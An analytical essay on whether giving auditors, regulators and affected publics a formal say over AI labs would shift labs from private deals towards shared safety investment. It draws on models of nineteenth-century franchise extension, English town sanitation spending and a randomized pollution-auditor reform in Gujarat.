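# How giving outside auditors, regulators and affected publics a formal voice over AI labs affects competition and safety investment

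## Who has a say over AI labs, and what more voices might change

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models create risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons, for many people who neither own the labs nor work for them. Governments, researchers and some of the labs have therefore proposed giving outsiders a say in how labs handle those risks. These outsiders include independent auditors, who check a lab's safety claims or practices and report on them; regulators, who have legal powers over the lab; and the affected public, who bear the risks without owning, running or regulating the lab.

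A say is formal when a law, a contract or a charter guarantees it. The holder has a right to receive information, give advice, get an answer, vote or block a decision. Newspapers and protesters influence labs too, but a lab that ignores them breaks no obligation.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argued that extending the vote to more people can turn politicians away from favours for a few and towards programmes that benefit many. Applied to AI, their argument implies that a lab that has to win over more parties would gain less from private arrangements and more from shared safety programmes. Private arrangements are deals that benefit chosen parties, such as contracts, exemptions, exclusive access or side payments. Shared safety programmes are standards, tests, research or incident reporting that several firms fund or follow and that also benefit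 others. If that is right, giving more parties a formal voice should also raise safety investment, which is the money a firm spends, the staff and computing power it uses, or the delay it accepts to lower the risk of harm.

### Who decides now

Four decisions matter most for safety: whether to train a new model, whether and how to release it, how well to guard it against theft, and how much to spend on safety work. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, point out that labs still face choices after release, because users keep finding abilities that the developer missed, and the lab may then have to restrict or recall the model.

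By default, executives make these decisions under a board of directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, gives the "ultimate determination" on development and deployment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway.

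Shareholders ordinarily elect the board, which gives them final control over executives. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened that control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the company's stock market listing, while the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from the Nasdaq rule that calls for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the company has used the exemption to put its president, the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

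At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists one exception, Zico Kolter, and commits the company to a second within a year of its October 2025 restructuring. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not named that person ten months after the restructuring. Investors have less power at these two labs than at most companies. Founders, trustees and foundation directors have more, and the people who bear the risks don't choose any of them.

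### Five degrees of formal voice

The weakest right is a right to information. When OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general secured advance notice of significant changes in the company's governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Notice gives her time to prepare an objection, but it does not by itself stop a change.

Next comes consultation, which lets the holder speak before the decision. Anthropic's board approves changes to the scaling policy "in consultation with" the trust, but the policy does not require the board to explain why it set the trust's advice aside. In a looser form of consultation, Anthropic once recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, count this among the more ambitious experiments of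 its kind, but stress that in such exercises the company decides who takes part, which questions are open and which recommendations are feasible.

A right to a reply is stronger, because the firm has to respond to what the holder asks. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the company's periodic assessments of the dangers of its models (Anthropic, 2026). The company has committed to carrying out any review the trust requests, but the review may stay private, so the company has to answer the trustees but not the public.

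A vote gives its holder a share in making a decision or in choosing who makes it. The trust has the second kind of vote, because it can elect most of Anthropic's directors.

The strongest form of say is the power to block a release. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff. The committee is also hard to call an outsider, since most of the foundation's directors also help run the company.

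Rights vary in both strength and breadth, meaning how many people hold them. A right can be strong but narrow, like a veto held by five people, or weak but broad, like a public comment period open to everyone. The theory from voting history concerns breadth, but most of the rights that labs have granted so far are narrow.

### Why labs underspend on safety

Much safety work is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone at once and no one can easily be excluded from it. A published method for catching dangerous behaviour in a model is a nearly pure example, because one lab's use of it doesn't limit another's and nobody can keep a rival from using it.

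Suppose a testing method costs 10 to develop and would reduce expected losses by 6 at each of three labs, for a total benefit of 18 (the numbers are invented). No lab will pay for it alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 6. If the labs split the cost, each would come out about 2.7 ahead, but a lab that let the other two pay would gain the full 6, which is the free-rider problem. If the method would also spare the public losses of 40, its total benefit would rise to 58, but each lab would still gain only 6.

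Losses that fall on people outside the company are common in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims bear costs that the company does not. The report also notes that a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave an early account of how competition affects investment in safety. Safety takes time and money, and a lab gives up the most by investing in it when being first is worth the most. Armstrong and colleagues had formally modelled a similar idea in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. The lab with the highest score wins the race, and cutting safety raises a lab's score.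 The winner avoids disaster with probability s, its own level of safety. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e measures how much a lab minds a rival's victory. If e is zero, a lab does equally well whoever wins and has no reason to cut safety. As e rises, each lab gains from reducing its safety a little, and its rivals gain from reducing theirs in response.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to roughly estimate the two forces. He calculates how large a cut in the risk of catastrophe a lab would require before accepting one more month of delay. Under a rule that binds all labs, the required cut equals the monthly discount rate r, which he sets at 0.25%. For N racing labs, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. The first term is N times r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. The second term reflects the prize for winning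 the race, where π is the prize's weight in the labs' payoff and κ measures how sharply the odds of winning respond to speed. With three labs, the terms are 0.75% and about 7.5%, so a racing lab would require a cut about 33 times as large as under the common rule.

These figures describe a scenario in which Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into making models more capable, and assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, the multiple falls to about seven. The more useful finding here is that one lab's restraint does little to reduce the risk. If one of the three labs slows almost to a stop, the others slow only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule holding all three to that pace lowers it to 6%.

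Anthropic has acted on this reasoning. In February 2026 it dropped its policy commitment to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, arguing that a pause by one lab would let less careful developers set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the collective action problem is real, but point out that the old commitment always had an escape clause and that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. A company has an obvious interest in finding that restraint is pointless, but the models do predict that a racing lab would find this argument persuasive.

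Some evidence suggests that competition does not always lead companies to underinvest in safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company put an earlier tier of safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, which would reduce the pressure to race. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which companies build products on a lab's model, and finds that competition generally leads those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The lab supplying the model may still invest too little, because it does not capture the full value of its spending. Underspending therefore looks most likely at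 the labs, and on costly measures that rivals would have to match.

### Claimants, information and penalties

Wider voice could change this by three routes, and they call for different reforms.

Giving affected publics a formal voice adds parties whose consent a lab may need. Suppose a lab needs the consent of k parties and can win each one over with a favour costing b, for a total of kb. A shared programme costs the same amount C however many people benefit, so it becomes the cheaper way to win consent once k exceeds C/b, provided the parties value it enough to consent in return. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) relies on a related point about ruling elites. A public good does not shrink when more people share it, so it becomes more attractive relative to seizing wealth as the elite grows. For a lab, k includes only the parties it has to win over, who can be far fewer than the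 people at risk. If a million residents have five representatives who decide by majority, k is three.

Auditors can give outsiders information that a lab might otherwise hide. Anderljung and colleagues note that tobacco companies hid evidence of harm for about fifty years, and they expect AI developers to face similar temptations. Buyers who cannot judge a model's safety will not pay extra for it, but an audit can help them judge. Audits can also help labs trust each other. Askell and colleagues list high trust among five conditions that make cooperation more likely, along with large shared gains, large shared losses if everyone defects, little exposure for a firm that cooperates alone, and little advantage for one that cheats. A lab that can check whether its rivals are complying has less reason to fear that its own compliance will put it at a disadvantage. However, even well-informed buyers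 may not care about harm to strangers.

Regulators add penalties. In the testing-method example, a fine of more than 3.3 on any lab that refuses to pay its third of the bill removes the gain from staying out. The effect depends largely on what the regulator penalises. In Gan's model, when every racing lab must raise the safety share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by speeding up, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. If a common rule also governs their pace, the risk falls to about 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge by six AI and chip companies that provides for audits but does not limit speed. Penalties can also make firms promise less. Not For Private Gain observes that the safety framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California law, where a breach brings penalties, is narrower than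 the company's older voluntary one.

The effects of information, claimants and penalties are hard to separate at AI labs because, for example, regulators both collect information and answer to voters. Other industries offer cases where they can be studied separately. In Gujarat, a change in who paid pollution auditors tests the effect of information. In Bangladesh, two factory safety programmes ran side by side, one with union votes and one without, which is about the closest historical test of the effect of claimants. Industry-run programmes in nuclear power and chemicals treat members that fall short differently, so comparing them provides evidence on penalties.

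### How wider voice could make things worse

The same rights could produce more private arrangements through capture, in which an overseer serves the firms it oversees. Anderljung and colleagues write that a lab can steer what its auditors find by selecting and paying them, setting their questions, controlling their access or deciding who sees the results. Their example is Enron, the energy company whose auditors failed to report its fraud, partly because they lacked independence from its management. A captured auditor can be worse than none because a clean report creates a false sense of security. Publics are vulnerable too. Cohen and Suzor draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 critique of citizen participation, which describes how those in power hold consultations so that they can claim to have considered every side while changing nothing.

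Outsiders may also keep their independence and use it to bargain for themselves. A government agency could trade its approval for early access to a model, or a town could trade its consent for jobs at a data centre. When only a few parties each hold a veto, each one's consent is worth a great deal to the lab, and a favour to each may be much cheaper than a programme for everyone. Adding a few strong voices could therefore increase side deals, even if adding many would reduce them.

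Formal oversight could also harm small firms. The costs of audits, reports and security rules do not shrink in proportion to a company's size, so a large lab can absorb them and may even welcome them if they keep competitors out. Anthropic favours having third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, but adds in a footnote that such a system should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Joint standards carry the same risk because the firms that write them are competitors, and Gan acknowledges that his own common rule raises questions of competition policy. If only the firms that wrote a standard could afford to meet it, it would look like a shared safety programme on paper but would be a private arrangement, because its benefits would go to chosen parties.

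## Britain's wider franchise and spending on public health

At the start of the nineteenth century, a British borough with as few as 100 voters could send members to Parliament, while Manchester had none. Three Reform Acts, in 1832, 1867 and 1884, raised the share of people who could vote to about one in five. Each act came from a Parliament that a smaller electorate had chosen, so existing voters were letting others dilute their vote. Their choice is hard to reconcile with many economic models of voting, because if politics is a contest over a fixed sum of money, every new voter leaves less for the old ones. Lizzeri and Persico explain it with a model in which politicians can offer a public good as well as money.

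### An election with two promises

Their simplest example has two parties and a population of identical citizens, each with one unit of money. A party can promise to tax away all the money and spend it on a public good, such as sewers, worth G to every citizen. Or it can promise to divide the money among whichever citizens it chooses, in any amounts. Half the population, the elite, can vote. One party announces its promise, the other sees it and responds, and each voter backs the party that offers them more.

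In an example with 100 people, only an elite of 50 can vote and G is 3. If the first party promises sewers, each voter can expect a benefit of 3. The second party has 100 units to hand out and must offer slightly more than 3 to win each vote, so it can win about 33 voters. It offers nothing to the other 17 voters or to the 50 people who cannot vote, and wins with about two thirds of the vote. If it had promised sewers instead, the parties would have tied.

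The first party would get a third of the vote by promising sewers, but even less by promising transfers. The second party would see the list of payments, leave a few people out, and use the savings to offer everyone else more.

If all 100 citizens can vote, the same money still buys about 33 votes, but that is only a third of the total, so a party offering transfers loses. The second party does better by promising sewers too. Each party then has an even chance of winning, and the winner builds the sewers. This leaves some of the elite better off and none worse off. Under the narrow franchise, two thirds of its members received 3 and the rest received nothing, whereas under universal suffrage they all receive 3. Any member unsure of being among the favoured two thirds would therefore prefer the wider franchise.

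Lizzeri and Persico compare only these two franchises, but the same steps work when any share s of the population can vote. Transfers worth slightly more than G can reach a fraction 1/G of the population, which is a fraction 1/(s × G) of the voters. Transfers win when that fraction is above one half, that is, when s × G is below 2.

With G at 3, parties switch from transfers to sewers when two thirds of the population can vote. Raising the franchise from 50% to 60% would therefore change nothing, because transfers would still win about 56% of the vote. If s × G is below 1, a party can give every voter more in cash than the sewers are worth, so the elite as a whole does better without sewers and would want to keep the franchise narrow. If G is below 2, transfers win even when everyone votes.

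Taken literally, the example implies that in Britain, with one person in five voting, sewers would have to be worth at least ten times their cost before promising transfers stopped being the winning strategy. The threshold is this high partly because the example assumes a party must spend either everything or nothing on the public good.

### Swing voters and loyal voters

The fuller model drops that restriction and lets parties promise any mix of transfers and public goods. Each extra pound spent on the public good adds less than the one before. Voters also have party loyalties unrelated to money, and in some groups more members will switch parties for a slightly better offer. Each party shifts money towards these swing voters until another pound would win no more votes there than elsewhere. Loyal groups get less, and may get no transfers at all when the public good is valuable enough to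 absorb most of the budget.

Those loyal groups gain from a wider franchise. Sewers please new voters at no extra cost, whereas parties offering transfers now have to compete for a larger electorate, so they put more of the budget into sewers. The most responsive group loses some of its transfers and never strictly gains. Unlike in the simple example, the elite is therefore not unanimous, but reform needs only a majority. Lizzeri and Persico prove that if the public good is valuable enough, but not so valuable that it already takes the whole budget, the groups without transfers make up more than half of the elite.

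Under the old franchise, no party wins over this majority by promising more sewers, because loyal voters rarely switch parties. A party that cut transfers to pay for sewers would lose more swing voters than it gained among the loyal ones.

If there is no public good to provide, the elite unanimously opposes reform, because parties would offer new voters a share of the money and every existing voter would receive less. The same happens when the public good is worth so little that every group in the elite still receives transfers. Elites in this model welcome new voters only when a serious common problem is going unsolved and most of the elite are missing out on transfers.

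The model also assumes that new voters respond less to offers than existing ones. If the new voters would readily switch parties for cash, parties might court them with cash. Lizzeri and Persico defend the assumption by noting that turnout and other forms of political influence rise with education and income. They also show that it can be relaxed. If every group in the elite has an equally large and responsive counterpart among the new voters, one unit of transfers buys half the vote share it did before, while the public good is as appealing as ever. However, they concede that an extra pound matters less to rich people, which would make poor voters more responsive. Later evidence from English towns suggests that this concession is important.

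### Cholera, favours and sewers

For the theory to explain the Reform Acts, public goods must have become more valuable to people who already had the vote. The growth of cities makes this plausible. Bradford grew by 78% in the 1820s and Manchester by 47%, but sewers and clean water supplies did not keep up. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–1832 and another 62,000 in 1848–1849. In 1838 William Farr wrote in an official report that epidemics starting in London's east end spread to the wealthier west and killed people there too.

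Many town governments were unfit to respond. Before 1835, town corporations held property much as private individuals did, and some let land to their own members for far less than it was worth. The Municipal Corporations Act of that year let people who paid the rates, the local property tax, elect three quarters of each council. It also required councils to spend any surplus for the public benefit.

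Reformers at the time linked narrow electorates to waste. In 1822 Lord John Russell, a future prime minister, told the House of Commons that 19 of 20 members from boroughs with fewer than 500 inhabitants had voted for spending he considered wasteful, compared with 47 of 113 members from boroughs with more than 5,000. Russell was campaigning for reform and chose which spending to count as wasteful, so his figures are weak evidence that small electorates caused waste. His speech is better evidence of motive, because in it a leading member of the elite argued for reform on the grounds that the existing system served the elite badly.

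The 1832 act nearly doubled the electorate, to about 800,000, and the 1867 act increased it by another 88%. The historians John Phillips and Charles Wetherell found that before 1832, someone who had voted Tory was almost as likely to vote Whig at the next election as to vote Tory again. After 1832, voters began to stick with a party. Lizzeri and Persico take this as a sign that candidates had been buying votes and that a larger electorate made buying them too expensive.

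Public spending shifted as the theory predicts. Local government's share of all government spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water, and paved and drained roads. Leaving war aside, total government spending did not rise as a share of the economy. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century.

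The timing is less clear evidence that the wider franchise raised spending. Social, economic and environmental services took 18% of public spending in both 1790 and 1840, eight years after the first Reform Act, and 35% by 1890. Local authorities' requests for subsidised sanitation loans rose from 11 million in 1848–1870 to 84 million in 1871–1897. The surge came after the reforms of the late 1860s, more than thirty years after the middle classes first gained the vote. Other things had also changed by then. As Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008) point out in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, Parliament required town corporations to take full charge of public health in 1875. National totals cannot separate the effect of new voters from that of such a law.

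### The threat of revolution

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed the leading rival explanation in 2000. In their account, the elite extends the vote because it fears a revolt in which it would lose all its wealth. It could offer the poor money instead, but they would have reason to doubt that the payments would continue once the danger had passed. The vote is harder to take back, and it gives the poor some control over future taxes and spending, which lets them claim part of the elite's wealth.

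If this is right, money should have moved from rich to poor after the reforms. The British record is mixed. Poor relief fell after 1832. Parliament made the bodies that ran poor relief less democratic while it opened up town councils, and the wealthiest property owners could cast up to six votes in elections for those bodies. This is hard to reconcile with a promise to redistribute. But direct taxes rose after 1870, and welfare payments grew after the 1890s. Trade unions also gained legal recognition and the right to strike after the 1867 reform, which probably raised wages.

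Historians disagree about how serious the danger of revolution was. The Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, reached their height in 1848, but their great demonstration that April achieved nothing. Lizzeri and Persico regard the threat theory and their own explanation as complementary, and think that neither is complete alone.

Italy's 1912 reform is a cleaner test of what happens when an elite gives more people the vote. It raised the number of voters from just under 3 million to 8.65 million but left the voting system and the boundaries of the 508 districts unchanged. In *Enfranchisement and Representation*, Larcinese (2023) could therefore compare districts that gained many voters with districts that gained few. Left-wing reformers won a larger share of the votes where more people had been enfranchised, but they did not win more seats. Revolutionary pressure was low when the prime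 minister proposed the reform, which counts against the threat theory.

The elite had other means of protecting itself. Reformers systematically lost in districts where political violence surged and in districts where conservative candidates had made a secret pact with a Catholic electoral organisation. If an elite can offset a reform by such means, extending the vote is a poor way to commit itself to future redistribution. However, the result covers only the first election after the reform, and the Socialists won in 1919 under a new electoral law.

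The two explanations also differ on when insiders will share power. Lizzeri and Persico argue that insiders who miss out on favours have their own reasons to let outsiders in, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson argue that insiders share power only while outsiders can hurt them.

### Did new voters want to pay for sewers?

The franchise varied widely between English and Welsh towns, so comparing them allows a closer test than national totals do. In 1865 one borough had 82% of its adult men on the electoral roll while another had 11.4%. Much of the gap came from local practice. For example, many poor tenants paid their rates through a landlord, and officials in different towns disagreed about whether these tenants could vote.

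Aidt and colleagues compared spending on sewers, water, streets and similar works in up to 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. They found that extending the franchise was associated with lower spending in boroughs where fewer than about 40% of adult men could vote, and with higher spending above that level.

Their explanation is that large manufacturers favoured spending because they needed reliable water and healthy workers, while shopkeepers, landlords and small manufacturers gained less and the rates fell heavily on them. Giving this middle class the vote brought in more taxpayers, which made the works cheaper for each of them, but it also gave control to people with less to gain. In their model, spending falls if the ratio of a wealthy capitalist's capital to a middle-class capitalist's exceeds the factor by which the number of taxpayers grows. If 400 middle-class taxpayers join 100 wealthy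 ones, the number grows fivefold, so spending falls only if each wealthy capitalist owns more than five times as much capital as each middle-class one. Workers reverse the effect when they gain the vote, because they cannot afford to stand for office themselves and so support wealthy candidates who will spend.

On this account, a narrow elite could be better for public health than a broader electorate, at least where the elite's business interests depended on clean water. In the published version, Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010) add that the national reforms might have been "Pareto inferior in the average borough", meaning that without them some people there could have been better off and nobody worse off.

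Chapman's larger study, *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, found the opposite pattern in 150 towns followed yearly from 1867 to 1900. He controlled for lasting differences between towns, national trends, and changes in population and crowding. Spending on public goods rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class and peaked when about half of adult men could vote. It then fell as poorer men gained the vote, by up to about 25% of the median town's spending per person.

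Chapman also used a series of national reforms between 1869 and 1878, which individual towns did not choose. The reforms shortened how long people had to live in a town and pay rates before they could vote, and they secured the vote for tenants who paid rates through a landlord. This raised the share of poor voters in some towns but not others, and taxes and spending then grew more slowly in the towns where the share rose. An earlier paper, *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure* (Chapman 2018), had found a similar effect after a reform in 1894. Towns that the reform democratised spent less on public works than towns that had become democratic earlier, especially where the old electorate had been mainly middle class.

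Chapman disagrees with Aidt and colleagues about both halves of the curve. His evidence is stronger because he has annual data and twice as many towns. When he repeated their analysis, he traced the difference in results to his larger dataset. His main estimate assumes that local officials did not adjust the electoral roll with council spending in mind, but the comparison based on national reforms depends less on that assumption.

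The disagreement rests on different assumptions about what clean water cost the poor. Aidt and colleagues assume that landlords bear the tax on rented homes, so that workers gain higher wages at no cost, but they believe their results would hold even if tenants bore part of the tax. Chapman assumes that better sanitation leaves poor households with less money for other things. A family short of food may reasonably prefer lower taxes to a new sewer, even if it would benefit from the sewer.

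Chapman concludes that demand for more spending cannot explain the extension of the vote, whether that demand came from the poor, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, or from the middle class, as Lizzeri and Persico propose. His results fit Lizzeri and Persico's theory better than this suggests, because spending did rise as the middle class gained the vote. They fit less well after poorer people gained it too. The town councils he studied could not legally provide welfare or education, so the main alternative to sewers was lower taxes. Lizzeri and Persico's model counts a tax cut as a transfer, since it leaves a voter with more private money. The poorer new voters seem to have responded strongly to that kind of transfer, which the model's assumption about responsiveness rules out.

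In the United States, early state constitutions restricted who could hold office as well as who could vote. *The political class and redistributive policies* (Corvalan, Querubin and Vicente, 2017) covers the 13 original states up to 1900. All except Pennsylvania began with property requirements for both. Delaware dropped its requirement for voters in 1792 but kept the one for state senators until 1897. At the state's 1831 constitutional convention, one delegate warned that without the requirement for senators, working people would make property owners "clothe and educate their children".

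Their model assumes that winners do what they personally want, whatever they promised. Suppose the richest 60% of citizens can vote but only the richest 20% can hold office, and that richer people want lower taxes. The typical voter would prefer someone of average means but must settle for the least wealthy person allowed to stand. If everyone gains the vote, the typical voter becomes poorer, but the least wealthy eligible candidate stays the same, so the policy does too. By contrast, Lizzeri and Persico assume parties keep their promises, so the winner's identity does not matter.

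Who can hold office does appear to affect spending. After a state ended its property requirement for senators, its spending per person rose by about 13%. Spending on education and welfare also grew as a share of the budget, and senators came from less privileged backgrounds. Ending the requirement for voters had no clear effect on spending. Corvalan and colleagues caution that states chose when to reform, so something else could have caused the increase. The finding about voters is less certain because only five states have spending records from both before and after that reform, compared with nine for the reform of office-holding. Every state ended the requirement for voters either first or at the same time, so the study measures what access to office adds once more people can vote, and does not show that voting rights are unnecessary.

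Evidence from other countries is mixed. Corvalan and colleagues cite research that found wider voting rights had no effect on spending in Norwegian municipalities, and other research that found electrification increased in South Africa after new groups gained the vote. Lizzeri and Persico cite a study of western Europe between 1830 and 1939, which found that extending the vote did not change the size of government but shifted spending towards public goods. Wider voting rights can therefore move money from private favours to public goods, but not reliably. Evidence from British towns suggests that the effect can reverse when the new voters are poor and have to help pay.

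### Two ways to map the model onto AI

One way to apply the model to AI is to treat officials as the parties and labs as the voters. Ministers and agency heads want labs to invest in their country, support their policies and share information. They can offer a few labs private arrangements or fund a shared safety programme, such as a public testing centre. If officials answer mainly to labs and their allies, private arrangements may be the easier way to win support. But those arrangements win over a smaller share of the people officials have to satisfy when auditors and the affected public are included.

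On this reading of the theory, a lab that receives few favours might support a wider say, because it has little to lose when favours shrink and would benefit from the shared programme along with everyone else. A lab with large government contracts is in the position of the swing voters, so the theory suggests it would resist.

The other way is to treat labs as the parties. A lab needs the approval of investors, customers and government ministries, and competes with a rival lab for it. The lab can offer each of them something private, such as better terms or early access to a model, or it can spend the money on safety measures that protect everyone. Suppose ten groups bear the risks of a lab's models, and the lab has a budget of 10. The safety measures would use the whole budget and be worth 3 to each group. Suppose also that the rival promises these measures. If only five of the groups can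 vote, the lab can win a majority by offering three of them slightly more than 3 each, at a cost of just over 9. If all ten can vote, it needs six of them, which would cost more than 18. That exceeds its budget, so it does better to match its rival's promise.

The two versions call for different reforms. If officials are doing the courting, the public needs a say over officials, for example over which labs receive contracts and exemptions, whereas if labs are doing it, the public needs a say over the labs. Both versions assume that promises are kept and that those with a say cannot leave. But a lab can revise a voluntary commitment, and investors and customers can leave.

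If safety measures raised prices or delayed new models, customers with a vote on a lab's safety policy would be in much the same position as Chapman's poorer ratepayers. They might vote for cheaper access even if they would benefit from the extra safety. People who bear the risks without buying the product would have less reason to object to higher prices or delays, so giving them a vote would be more likely to raise safety investment.

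Existing voters would also need options other than those insiders propose. In the American states, the right to choose among wealthy candidates seems to have made little difference until less wealthy people could stand for office. The same limit would apply at a lab if the public could vote only on plans drafted by executives. A seat on the board, or a right to put a safety proposal to a vote, would give outsiders some control over the options.

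## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the question of who pays them

A Victorian ratepayer could see whether the council had built a sewer, but outsiders usually need an auditor to tell them whether an AI lab has done the safety work it promised. An experiment with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

Gujarat has three of India's five most polluted rivers, even though the law lets its regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, close plants and cut off their electricity. In 1996 the state's High Court responded to weak enforcement by requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to both the plant and the board.

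The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants still chose their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency brought in work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them.

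### Four changes at once

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this type of audit. They randomly chose 233 for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one.

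The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each reformed plant, which had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

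Each change would probably have had little effect by itself. If only their pay had risen, auditors could have kept the extra money without doing more work, or passed some of it back to the plant. With repeat checks but no random assignment, they would still have wanted to please a plant that might rehire them. Random assignment would have done little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

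The researchers therefore tested the changes as a package and cannot determine how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began, while it stayed flat at the other plants.

### Honest reports and cleaner water

To check the old system's accuracy, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of unreformed plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

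The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed system, so an influx of more honest auditors cannot explain the drop.

The averages imply a large rise in detection. At unreformed plants, about 44 of every 100 readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16, or roughly a third of the violations. At reformed plants, about 39 were over the limit and auditors reported about 33, or 85%. These detection rates would be somewhat too high if auditors also reported some clean readings as dirty. Some false reporting continued under the reform, since auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

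About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the unreformed ones. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They argue against capping, because those plants had a record of violations and the readings were probably genuine.

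The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because the board's penalties made an honest report much riskier for them than for plants near the limit. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants at less than one and a half times the limit.

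Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, the board began changing its rules to make audits independent in response to the findings.

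### Why extra inspections achieved less

The same team ran a second experiment alongside the first, on government inspections. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by a research network that took part, describes a sample of 960 plants, 481 of them eligible for extra visits. Each eligible plant would receive at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the following three quarters. The extra visits were assigned at random, so the board could not steer them towards particular plants. The programme roughly doubled inspections, from two to four per plant each year, according to 3ie (2019), and early results showed more citations for violations.

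Choosing the right plants to inspect mattered more than inspecting more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) used the experiment to model how the board and the plants behave. In its simulations, inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the board chose which plants to visit as when the same number were assigned at random. When the board chose, half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten.

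This is probably because a random visit will often find a plant that is clean or only slightly over the limit, and the board rarely imposes costly penalties on such plants, as described above. Suppose that 10 plants out of 100 are extreme polluters that would clean up if an inspector came (the numbers are invented). Thirty random visits to different plants would reach three of them on average. If the board could narrow its search to 30 plants that included nine of the ten, the same staff would get three times as many extreme polluters to clean up.

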